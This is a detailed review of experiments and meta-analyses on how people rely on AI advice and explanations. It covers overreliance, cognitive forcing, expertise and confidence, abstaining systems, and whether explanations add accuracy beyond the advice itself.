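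The evidence for this pattern is moderate. The effect of highlighting on acceptance of wrong advice changed significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039), but its effect on how often people chose the right profession did not (p = 0.118). The experiment used only 14 biographies with wrong advice, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not for differences between biographies other than difficulty, so a few unusual biographies could have influenced the result. On the hardest biographies, people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong advice than those without, but the difference is too uncertain to count as a harmful effect.

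### Higher stakes

The larger bonus reduced overreliance in the mazes, as expected if people check more when a correct answer is worth more. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite in a different task. Participants examined pictures of invented creatures made of eight blocks and judged whether each had an imaginary bone disease, defined as showing at least two symptoms. They diagnosed 40 creatures alone and then the same 40 in a new order with AI-only advice, which was right for 28 of them.

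In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild, and participants expected a £1.50 bonus that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. In the raised-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, the treatment was invasive, and participants expected a £4.50 bonus that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. Everyone received £4.50 in the end. The analysis covered 52 people, 24 in the low-stakes group and 28 in the raised-stakes group.

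People with raised stakes took longer over each decision when they had advice, but were no more accurate and accepted significantly more wrong advice. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they typically kept their answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% for people with low stakes (p = 0.054). With low stakes, a typical increase in decision time roughly tripled the odds of keeping a correct answer, but with raised stakes it left the odds almost unchanged. These estimates support a weaker claim than Johnson's conclusion that longer deliberation under raised stakes went with more reliance on wrong advice.

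A likely reason for the conflict with the maze result is that extra effort has different effects in the two tasks. Someone who keeps working on a maze will eventually find the exit, but looking longer at an unclear picture may only make her less sure of her first answer, so that she turns to the system for reassurance. Johnson suggests something similar, but the experiment did not test it.

It is also unclear whether the experiment changed how much people felt was at stake, because the typical importance rating for the diagnoses was 5, the maximum, in both groups. The groups also had different targets, and a target of 90% might affect people differently from a larger bonus or a more serious disease. With 52 participants, the result gives some reason to doubt that higher stakes always make people more careful, but it is not enough to show that higher stakes make them less careful.

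### Making people think first

Designers can also try to make people think about a case even when they would not choose to. Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision so that the person reasons more carefully. Doctors already use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. AI systems usually do it by making people think before they see the advice or before they can accept it.

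Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions. They suspected that people seldom study each explanation and instead form a general impression of the system's competence, and that the mere presence of explanations may contribute to this impression. If so, better explanations would help little until people had a reason to read them.

Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had little carbohydrate but a similar flavour, picking each from a list of about ten. A simulated system suggested replacements and showed how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. One group worked without AI, and the other five saw this help in different ways:

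- Two groups saw it immediately. For one of them, the system also gave its confidence when it was unsure.
- One group saw it only after clicking a button to ask for it.
- One group answered first, then saw it and could change their answer.
- One group waited 30 seconds for it while a message claimed that the system was processing the image.

The last three are the forcing designs. Together, they significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the help immediately, though people still accepted some wrong suggestions where they would have done better alone. The designs that reduced overreliance most also got the worst ratings from users. The benefit was greater for people with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy mental effort, so forcing may help least with people who are least inclined to check.

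According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of the experiment, forcing also made people rely less on right suggestions, not only on wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the error rate. In a task with two possible answers, a design that lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 12 percentage points and of right advice by 4 would raise accuracy only if more than a quarter of the advice was wrong. Rejecting a wrong suggestion helps less in the meal task, because the person still has to find a good combination among about 100.

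Vasconcelos and colleagues fit forcing into their theory by suggesting that it makes simply accepting the advice more burdensome. During a 30-second wait, for example, a participant cannot save time by accepting the advice, so she might use the wait to examine the meal. Srinivasan and Thomason found that a 10-second pause reduced overreliance among people who trusted the system highly, which is consistent with this explanation.

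*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) identifies a limit of such designs: they make people consider the alternatives, but the system still explains only its own recommendation. A participant judging a loan application who has to wait before seeing the system's "no" may think harder about the application, but gets no help finding reasons for a "yes".

Giving people more to think about does not reliably help either. In the diabetes experiment from *Engaging with AI*, one group entered their own confidence and another answered questions meant to make them reflect on the system's suggestion. Neither group became significantly more accurate. Showing the system's confidence did improve accuracy, but the paper is inconsistent about which other designs worked. Its summary names text explanations, while its detailed results name visual ones. The groups were also too small to rank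 the designs.

### Explanations with a part left out

Forcing can also work through the explanation itself. De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested partial explanations, which were meant to be usable only if people engaged with the problem. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network in which each connection had a length. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a full one or a partial one.

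Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, though the results varied with people's need for cognition and the difficulty of the task. This is hard to reconcile with the cost-benefit argument, because leaving something out should make an explanation harder to use, and people in the maze studies accepted more wrong advice when the path was harder to follow. A complete explanation may make people feel that the checking has already been done, while a partial one may prompt them to do some of it themselves. The shortened path in the third maze study differed because it ended exactly where the mistake was, which made checking easier.

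Extra thought helps with both of de Jong and colleagues' tasks. A person can add up the lengths of another route to see whether it is shorter, or reread a sentence and notice a misspelt word. A participant judging a loan application with part of an explanation could think for just as long and still not know whether the applicant will repay.

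## What expertise changes

A loan officer could probably make better use of a partial explanation than a novice could, because she has seen which kinds of applicants default. She might also be more confident in her first answer and less willing to change it for a better one. Expertise can therefore affect both how well people tell good advice from bad and how much advice they accept.

### Four ways to be a novice

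Someone described as a novice may have little knowledge of the subject, low skill at the particular task, little experience with AI, or little confidence in her own knowledge. These often go together, but not always:

| Person and task | Knows the subject | Good at the task | Used to AI | Sure of herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI engineer naming a rare warbler | No | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Person who expects to get five of six logic questions right and gets two | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |
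| Pathologist making a diagnosis from a slide that usually also needs a molecular test | Yes | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Person who learned to recognise Art Deco buildings from right labels and false explanations | Little | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |

Knowing the subject helps people see what is wrong with an explanation. Their skill relative to the system's determines whether accepting more advice would make them more accurate. Experience with AI may change how they read the display. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, for instance, text explanations persuaded people without AI experience almost as often when the advice was wrong as when it was right. Confidence affects whether people are willing to change their answers.

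Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, distinguish knowledge of the task from familiarity with AI. They use "knowledge imbalance" for situations where the system is much more accurate than the person working alone. Because the term compares a person with a system, even a specialist like the pathologist can be the less accurate of the two.

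Participants identified uncommon birds with an AI system's help. The team avoided species with descriptive names, because anyone can check whether a "red-winged blackbird" has red wings. Some participants only asked for a suggestion, while others first described features of the bird for the system to use. Those who described features agreed with the system more and had a higher opinion of it. Agreement is useful if the system is nearly always right, but it doesn't show that people could recognise its mistakes.

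### Familiar and unfamiliar digits

Studies of experts and novices usually compare different people, who may also differ in age, confidence or experience with AI. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* avoids this problem by giving the same 96 people a familiar task and an unfamiliar one. The participants, all native English speakers recruited online, judged a neural network's labels for handwritten digits. Half of the digits were ordinary Arabic numerals and half were from Kannada, a script used in southern India.

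Before each half, participants saw a typical image of each digit with its name. They then rated 21 labels, 9 of them wrong, on the same 1-to-5 scale as in the earlier digit experiments, but this time everyone saw the three most similar training images. The researchers counted a rating of 4 or 5 as accepting the label and 1 or 2 as calling it an error.

| | Arabic numerals | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
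| Average rating of right labels | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average rating of wrong labels | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Right labels recognised as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Time spent on right labels | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong labels | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

Unfamiliarity made wrong labels much harder to catch but had a smaller effect on right ones. It raised the average rating of wrong labels by one point, about five times as much as explanations did in the earlier digit experiments. The percentages seem to leave out undecided ratings of 3, since the count for right Kannada labels includes only 1,097 of the 1,152 expected ratings.

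The researchers suggest that people who can read a script know how far a digit can vary before it becomes a different one. An English reader knows that a 2 may have a loop at the bottom and still be a 2. She can compare a Kannada digit with the typical image but doesn't know which differences matter. People also spent no longer on wrong Kannada labels than on wrong Arabic ones, so they did not make up for their lack of knowledge by looking harder.

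Participants rated the examples as slightly more helpful for wrong Kannada labels (3.71 out of 5) than for wrong Arabic ones (3.49), although they caught far fewer of the Kannada errors. Their trust in the system did not differ significantly between the scripts. Everyone saw examples, so the experiment cannot show whether the examples helped or misled people, and it does not support the paper's statement that explanations did not improve the detection of Kannada errors.

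Similar images may be a poor choice for people who don't know the subject. When the network mislabels an odd-looking digit, software searches for the training images that most resemble it and finds other odd-looking ones, which can make the wrong label seem reasonable. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tried showing typical members of the predicted class instead. Their software works in three steps:

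1. It builds a prototype of each digit by taking the median value of every pixel across the training images.
2. It finds the parts of the image that matter most to the network when it recognises that digit.
3. It picks the three training images that match the prototype most closely in those parts.

A mislabelled digit tends to look out of place beside these images, even to someone who can't read the script. The researchers tested this on 98 people, who judged 36 Kannada labels, half of them wrong. People shown typical examples gave wrong labels an average rating of 2.49, while people shown similar examples gave them 2.83. The two groups rated correct labels almost the same (4.33 and 4.35). The group shown typical examples judged 70% of all labels correctly, compared with 65% for the other group, and took about 13 seconds per label instead of 16.

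Because the typical examples helped with wrong labels without making people doubt right ones, they should be useful whatever the error rate. But the gain is modest and comes from clean images of single digits. Participants did not find the typical examples more helpful or trust the system more. The examples also describe the class better than they describe the network's decision, so a developer looking for the cause of a mistake might prefer the similar images.

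### Tutors and online participants

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited through Prolific. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise is sincere and specific and credits the student's effort, so "good job" alone would not qualify. Two senior tutors labelled the examples, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements.

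Everyone first completed a short lesson on effective praise. They then judged 20 examples in each of five conditions: without AI, with a label from GPT-4 ("correct" or "incorrect"), with the label and written reasoning, with the label and highlighted words, and with all three. The AI was right on 16 of the 20 examples in each condition. The team made sure the AI's first five labels were right so that people wouldn't lose confidence in it early.

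| Condition | Overreliance: tutors | Overreliance: online | Underreliance: tutors | Underreliance: online | Accuracy: tutors | Accuracy: online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Label only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Label and reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| Label and highlights | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% | 70.7% | 76.2% |
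| All three | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% | 72.9% | 76.8% |

The figures for reliance without AI are a baseline showing how often people made a mistake on examples that the AI would have got wrong or right. More than half of the "overreliance" in this table would therefore have occurred without any advice.

Online participants accepted significantly more wrong advice than tutors did, and rejected significantly less right advice, when they saw the AI's label alone, with highlights, or with both highlights and written reasoning. The groups did not differ significantly on either measure when they had no AI or when the label came with written reasoning only. Across both groups, written reasoning increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, while highlights had no significant effect on either. Neither type of explanation significantly improved accuracy, although people took roughly 10 to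 13 seconds per example with explanations and 6 or 7 with the label alone.

Reasoning may have led the tutors to accept almost as much advice as the online participants already did. It raised overreliance by 9 points among the tutors and by 4 among the online participants. The remaining gap of about 5 points was not significant, but it could still be real because each person saw only four wrong labels per condition.

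Without AI, the tutors, whom Chen and colleagues call experts, were right slightly less often than the online participants, whom they call novices. The groups' different responses to advice therefore cannot come from a difference in measured skill. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. Tutors may have felt surer of their judgement, as the team suggests, but the study did not measure confidence. Some may also have had reasonable objections to the official answers, since even the two senior tutors did not always agree.

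The online participants were more accurate mainly because they accepted more advice from a system that was usually right. When shown only the label, they accepted right advice 7.2 percentage points more often than tutors did, and wrong advice 9.5 points more often. If these acceptance rates stayed the same, the two groups would be equally accurate at an error rate of 7.2 / (7.2 + 9.5), or about 43%, and the tutors would be slightly more accurate if half the labels were wrong. Both groups would have reached 80% accuracy by accepting every label.

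### People who overestimate their skill

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of people who are bad at something to overestimate their ability. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) examined whether such people rely too little on AI. Their 249 online participants read short passages and answered four-option logic questions. They answered each question before seeing the AI system's advice, and could then change their answer. The system was right on four of the six questions in each of two rounds.

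After each round, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right. The team compared this estimate with the actual number and divided people into three groups. These are the results for the first round:

| | Underestimated | Estimated accurately | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the advice when they disagreed with it | 50% | 53% | 32% |
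| Relative AI reliance | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Relative self-reliance | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overestimated themselves switched to correct advice less than half as often as those who estimated accurately. He and colleagues conclude that overestimating one's own ability leads people to rely too little on advice. That is plausible, but the way they formed the groups could produce much of the pattern by itself. Suppose two people each expect to get four questions right. The first accepts correct advice and gets four right, so her estimate is accurate. The second rejects the same advice and gets three right, so he is classed as an overestimator because he rejected the advice, even though he was no more confident than she was.

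This would also explain why the overestimators had the lowest relative self-reliance, although the difference from the accurate group was not significant. Overconfident people should keep their own answers more often, whether right or wrong. But people who score low for any reason, including giving up right answers, tend to end up in the overestimating group.

Between the two rounds, half the participants received a tutorial. They answered four more questions, saw the correct answers, and read why any wrong choice was wrong. The system was wrong on two of the four, so participants also saw it make mistakes. The other half answered the same questions without feedback.

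The 87 people who had misjudged their score before the tutorial became more accurate about it, with their average error falling from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The effect on reliance seemed to depend on the direction of their earlier misjudgement:

| | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimators: relative AI reliance | 24% | 36% |
| Overestimators: relative self-reliance | 29% | 52% |
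| Underestimators: relative AI reliance | 68% | 45% |
| Underestimators: relative self-reliance | 72% | 30% |

The declines among underestimators were significant, but the improvements among overestimators did not meet the team's strict threshold for significance. The researchers suggest that underestimators became overconfident after learning that they had done well, or lost trust in the system after seeing it fail.

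Chance could produce the same pattern. People who score unusually high or low on six questions usually score closer to the average on the next six, with or without a tutorial. The team formed the groups partly from first-round scores, so chance alone would tend to lower the underestimators' scores and raise the overestimators'. The before-and-after comparison covers only people who received the tutorial. A comparison of all participants' second rounds, with and without the tutorial, found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. The tutorial may have had opposite effects on the two groups, but these data are weak evidence for that.

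Half the participants also saw an explanation that highlighted the five pieces of text most important to a trained model. These explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, reliance or how well people judged their own scores. Only 28% of the people who saw the explanations rated them helpful or very helpful. The researchers suspect that readers still had to work out how the highlighted pieces fitted together.

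### Confidence and a system that sometimes stays silent

Asking about confidence before the task avoids defining it by the result. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, an experiment on abstention, where a system withholds advice on some cases. Online participants rated their own financial skill, and the researchers called the 115 with the highest ratings experts and the other 340 non-experts. These labels reflect only how people saw themselves, since nobody needed a qualification or a job in finance.

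Participants made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were equally good. People chose first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their choice. They received no feedback on how their choices turned out. One group always got advice. The other group read that the system would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the middle four decisions it displayed "No advice available." The researchers chose those two at random, so the lack of advice was unrelated to the difficulty of the decision.

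In the last two decisions, the system advised everyone and always recommended a good option other than the participant's first choice. The table shows how often people switched to it.

| | System that always advised | System that sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| High perceived expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower perceived expertise | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention raised acceptance among people who considered themselves experts and lowered it slightly, but not significantly, among the others. The difference between the two groups was significant. When the team replaced perceived expertise with how often people's first answers were right, the effect of abstention did not differ significantly between more and less accurate people. This suggests that confidence mattered more than competence, though eight decisions give only a rough measure of competence.

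When their first choice was poor, confident people who always received advice accepted less of it as the session went on (from 57% to 41%), while those who had experienced abstention did not become less receptive. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the mental effort of repeatedly comparing advice with one's own judgement. Confident people did report less effort with the abstaining system (2.14 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but the team estimates that this accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of increased acceptance, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained.

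On the two decisions where one group got no advice, the other group got a recommendation for a different good option, even if they had already chosen a good one. So the experiment compares no advice with advice that was often unnecessary. All the advice was also right, so the experiment cannot show whether abstention makes confident people more likely to accept wrong advice. A real system would presumably abstain when it was likely to be wrong, which could improve the advice it did give, but people would also be less likely to suspect its remaining mistakes.

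### Whether novices simply overrely

Some evidence supports the common claim that novices accept too much advice. The online participants in the tutoring study accepted more wrong advice than the tutors did. According to *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts*, Nourani and colleagues found that novices overestimated a system's accuracy even after seeing several of its mistakes.

But novices also reject a lot of good advice. In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw AI-only advice switched to it only 30% of the time when it would have corrected their answer. The abstention study included people who thought they knew about money, though most of them were probably novices by the usual definition. They rejected most of the advice from the system that always gave it, even though that advice was never wrong.

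High overreliance can also result from a sensible strategy, as it did for the non-experts in the bird experiment, who could identify hardly any of the birds themselves. To do better than copying the advice, people like them need a reliable sign that it is wrong, such as a typical example that clearly doesn't match.

The experiments better support a narrower claim, that people who lack knowledge of a subject are worse at telling right advice from wrong. This was clearest in the experiment with Kannada digits. Whether they accept too much or too little advice depends on other things, probably including their self-confidence. Giving them knowledge may help them reject bad advice, but it can also lower their trust. In a lending experiment by Dikmen and Burns, described in the same summary, novices who received background information on what affects a loan made fewer risky investments, sometimes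 against the system's advice, and trusted the system less.

### From novices to professionals

Expertise is often narrow. Searston and Tangen, also cited in *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts*, found that fingerprint examiners were faster and more accurate than novices with fingerprints but no better with upside-down faces. A professional using an AI system outside her specialty may therefore behave much like a novice, though she may be more confident.

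Studies of professionals in their own fields have mixed results. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while less experienced ones were more easily misled by wrong advice. They also cite a study of three radiology departments, two of which stopped considering the AI's input because reconciling it with their own judgement was too much work. Gomez and colleagues, however, cite studies in which experienced users recognised wrong recommendations and overrode them, even when this took extra effort.

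Wolczynski and colleagues argue that their result should extend to professionals, who also tend to be confident. But professionals' confidence often has a better basis than a high self-rating in a survey, so they may be right to reject more advice. They may also use the system for years and answer for its mistakes, whereas the study's participants used it for about 15 minutes. The researchers call for tests with professionals over longer periods.

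Studies of novices are most likely to apply to professionals when they test something that requires no special knowledge, such as whether people notice that an explanation contradicts itself. We can't learn from them how many wrong diagnoses a radiologist would catch, or whether a display that helps novices would help her.

The same display could make novices more accurate and professionals less accurate, even if both groups responded to it in the same way. Suppose an explanation makes people switch to the system's answer in an extra 20% of disagreements, without helping them tell when the system is right. With a loan system that is right 80% of the time, a novice who is right 60% of the time alone would gain 0.2 × (80 − 60), or 4 percentage points. A loan officer who is right 85% of the time alone would lose 1 percentage point.

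## What explanations add to accuracy across studies

An explanation that only makes people switch to the system's answer more often would help the novice and harm the loan officer. Single experiments often disagree because so much depends on who takes part and how good the system is. Researchers have therefore combined them in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. The averages differ greatly depending on what the researchers compare explained advice with.

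### Three comparisons

The loan participant judged 60 applicants correctly alone and 78 with explained advice, while the system judged 80 correctly. Suppose similar people given AI-only advice judge 77 correctly.

| Explained advice compared with | Correct answers in the comparison | Difference | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 60 | +18 | The advice and the explanation together |
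| AI-only advice | 77 | +1 | The explanation |
| The better of person and system alone | 80 | −2 | Human–AI synergy |

The same 78 correct answers can count as a large success, a trivial gain or a small failure, depending on the comparison. Comparing explained advice with no advice mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the advice itself. Comparing it with the better of the person alone and the AI alone is useful to an organisation that could let the AI decide by itself, but isolating the explanation's effect also requires a group that receives AI advice without explanations.

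Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared people's decisions with no advice, with AI advice alone and with AI advice plus an explanation. They recruited 300 people online. Half used census profiles to predict who had a high income, and half used defendants' records to predict who would reoffend. Each task had 50 people in each of the three conditions. Everyone did 10 practice cases and 50 test cases, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

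The explanations were rules called anchors. An anchor lists a few facts that are enough to determine the system's prediction, even if the other facts change. For a loan, it might be "two late payments and an income below $45,000". This is close to the reverse of a counterfactual explanation, which lists changes that would alter the prediction.

When predicting incomes, a task on which the system was right about 84% of the time, people given advice with explanations were significantly more accurate than people given no advice. People given AI advice without explanations were also significantly more accurate than those given none, and the two advised groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the AI-only group, they could easily have concluded that the explanations had improved decisions. When predicting reoffending, where the system was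 right about 69% of the time and people alone about 64%, the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

Only 14 of the 200 people who received advice were more accurate than that advice. Ten of them had no explanations and four had explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. People followed correct advice more often than wrong advice, so they had some sense of when the system was mistaken, but explanations did not noticeably improve this sense.

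### When person and system are equally good

People had little chance of outperforming a system that predicted 84% of incomes correctly. Participants had a better chance in the law-school task described earlier, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), because the system was about as accurate as they were.

Suppose the loan participant and the system are each right on 70 of 100 applicants, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 49, only the system on 21, only the participant on 21, and neither on 9. She judges advice as well as she did in the session where she got 78 correct answers, so she switches to right advice 75% of the time and keeps her own answer 50% of the time when the advice is wrong. She finishes with 49 + 15.75 + 10.5, or about 75 correct answers.

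That is 5 more than either got right alone, whereas the same skill left her 2 short of the system that was right 80 times. With an equally accurate system, she achieves synergy if she switches to right advice more often than to wrong advice. With a better system, she also has to make up for each time she wrongly overrules it. Researchers' choice of system can therefore make synergy easy or hard to achieve before they design any explanation.

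### Putting results on one scale

A gain of three percentage points may be large in one experiment and small in another, depending on how much participants' scores vary. Meta-analyses therefore usually express results as a standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation of individual scores

The standard deviation describes how far individuals typically are from the average. It was about 11 percentage points in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, so a standardised difference of 0.5 would mean 5.5 points there, and a difference of 0.1 would mean about 1 point. If scores follow a bell curve and the difference is 0.5, a randomly chosen member of the better group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 64% of the time. At 0.1, the figure is about 53%, close to the 50% expected if the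 groups did not differ.

Shorter sessions shrink the standardised difference even when the gain in percentage points is the same, because they make individual scores noisier and so increase the standard deviation. If someone is right 70% of the time in the long run, their score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points over 50 cases, but 11.8 over 15. Any conversion from standardised differences back to percentage points is therefore rough.

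### The largest meta-analysis of explanations

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was the first attempt to average these results, and it covered nine articles. People did better with explained advice than with no advice, by 0.59 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.79). The difference between explained advice and AI advice without explanations was 0.07 (95% interval −0.15 to 0.30), so it remained unclear whether the explanations helped, harmed or did nothing.

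They also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in another, similar study would probably fall. When they compared explained advice with AI-only advice, the interval ran from −0.59 to 0.74, which includes both substantial harm and substantial benefit. Some of the extreme results came from small groups. The largest improvement was in the insulin experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, who had about 15 people per condition and did not conclude that explanations had improved decisions.

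In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) tripled the number of articles to 27, containing 33 studies. Included studies had to measure how often people made the right decision, show the explanation while they were deciding, and give different participants different kinds of support. Haag left out proxy tasks, in which people predict what the system will do.

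Explained AI advice improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no advice (0.28 to 0.76; about 4,600 participants), but by only 0.09 compared with AI advice without explanations (0.01 to 0.16; about 7,700 participants). With a standard deviation of 11 points, these differences would be about 6 points and 1 point. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice itself, not the explanations.

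The difference of 0.09 is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but almost no single experiment could have detected it. Researchers would need about 1,900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and Alufaisan and colleagues had 50. Their failure to find a significant benefit is therefore compatible with Haag's average.

Accuracy can also rise by one point without people judging the advice any better. The loan participant would gain as much by switching to the AI's answer in an extra 5% of disagreements, chosen at random. Haag's average covers only accuracy, so it cannot show whether explanations helped people recognise the AI's mistakes or just made them follow its advice more often.

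### How far the average can be trusted

Haag's result does not depend on any one study. The estimate stays between 0.08 and 0.10 when each study is left out in turn. This is useful because accounts of some studies conflict. Haag says that Bansal and colleagues' explanations improved accuracy over AI-only advice, but Guo and colleagues, who reanalysed the law-school task, reported no improvement. Even if Haag has misread Bansal and colleagues' study, the average would hardly change.

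The results vary more than chance would explain. An estimated half of the variation between them reflects real differences between studies (*I*² = 50%). Removing the five most unusual results reduces *I*² to 15% but leaves the average at 0.10. Most studies therefore fit a small benefit, but a few found something quite different. In three experiments on whether mushrooms are safe to eat, one of them at a public art festival, explanations improved decisions. In a lending experiment by Bauer and colleagues, explanations sometimes led people to follow wrong predictions and lowered accuracy.

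A more serious doubt concerns the quality of the studies. Haag used a standard questionnaire developed for medical trials to rate each study's risk of bias, which is the risk that the way researchers ran or reported the study pushed its result in one direction. For example, researchers might not explain how they assigned people to groups, or might exclude participants after seeing how they did. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

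| Studies comparing explained with AI-only advice | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

The weaker the study, the larger the reported benefit, and the differences between the three levels are significant (p = 0.02). Without the four high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. (Haag calls the estimate for studies with some concerns significant as well, but the interval given for it also includes zero.)

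Four studies are too few to prove that poor methods caused the larger effects, since those studies may also have used tasks in which explanations help more. An average of 0.07 is very close to 0.09. The interval from −0.01 to 0.15 fits a small benefit better than harm and makes a large average benefit very unlikely. Although it includes zero, it does not show that explanations have no effect. Haag also found no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished, which would have inflated the average.

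In the comparison with no advice, by contrast, the low-risk studies found a larger benefit (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37), though the difference could be due to chance. Doubts about study quality therefore apply much less to the value of advice than to what explanations add.

Haag counted some groups that saw the system's confidence as AI-only, which may have lowered the average effect of explanations. Seeing the system's confidence may itself help people spot mistakes, leaving explanations less to add. Schemmer and colleagues' meta-analysis instead counted confidence scores as explanations. The two reviews share several studies, so their similar averages are not independent confirmation.

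Haag covered feature-based, example-based and counterfactual explanations, so the result can't be assumed to hold for the fluent paragraphs that language models now write. The result also isn't specific to novices. One pooled study, on neurological diagnosis, tested people with medical training, although another in the same article tested members of the public.

### One significant type is not a winning type

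Haag also calculated an average for each type of explanation, again compared with AI-only advice:

| Type | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only the feature-based average is significantly above zero, but each row compares one explanation type with AI-only advice, not with the other types. When Haag tested the differences between types directly, the result was far from significant (p = 0.49), so these averages don't establish that feature-based explanations work better than the others.

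This can happen because of how wide the intervals are. Most of the studies used feature-based explanations, so the average for those is fairly precise. The average for examples is only 0.04 lower, but its interval is more than twice as wide. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the advantage of features over examples between −0.18 and 0.26, and their advantage over counterfactuals between −0.12 and 0.38. Examples could easily be as good as features or better, and researchers may have tested them on too few people to tell.

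The explanation types also appeared in different experiments, with different tasks and systems, so even a significant difference between them might have come from the tasks. The counterfactual category is mixed too, because Haag included anchors in it. The counterfactual average therefore includes Alufaisan and colleagues' rules, although these list facts that are enough to determine the advice and do not show what would change it.

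Haag uses cognitive fit theory, a 1990s theory about tables and graphs, to explain why no explanation type was clearly best. It holds that people perform well when the form of the information suits the mental work the task requires. A graph is good for seeing a trend, and a table for looking up a figure. Similarly, an example might help someone compare photographs of mushrooms but not assess a borrower's finances. The theory is consistent with the direct comparisons of explanation types, in which no type was best across tasks. Haag did not test it, which would require rating how well each explanation suited its task and checking whether the ratings predicted the results.

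### Beating the better of the two

Haag's averages don't show whether people given advice with explanations did better than the system would have done alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, using 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the system alone and the two together.

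People working with AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The shortfall was 0.27 in tasks with a fixed set of answers. In tasks where people created something, such as text or images, the combination outperformed the better of the two by 0.19, but that estimate rests on only 34 of the 370 results and its interval includes zero.

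Most of the pattern depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the system, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the system outperformed people, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an equally accurate system for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | System alone | Together |
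|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement. The figures fit this suggestion. If people switched to the system's answer in a random 78% of disagreements about hotel reviews, they would be right 55 + 0.78 × (73 − 55), or 69% of the time, which is the accuracy observed. This result can therefore be explained without any ability to tell good advice from bad. Random switching on the bird task would have produced an accuracy between 73% and 81%. People reached 90%, so they must have chosen well when to switch.

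Another, simpler reason for the pattern is that a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. When the person is better than the system, she can do as well as she would alone by ignoring all the advice, which comes naturally if she trusts her own judgement, but she can match a better system only by accepting every recommendation, including those that look wrong to her.

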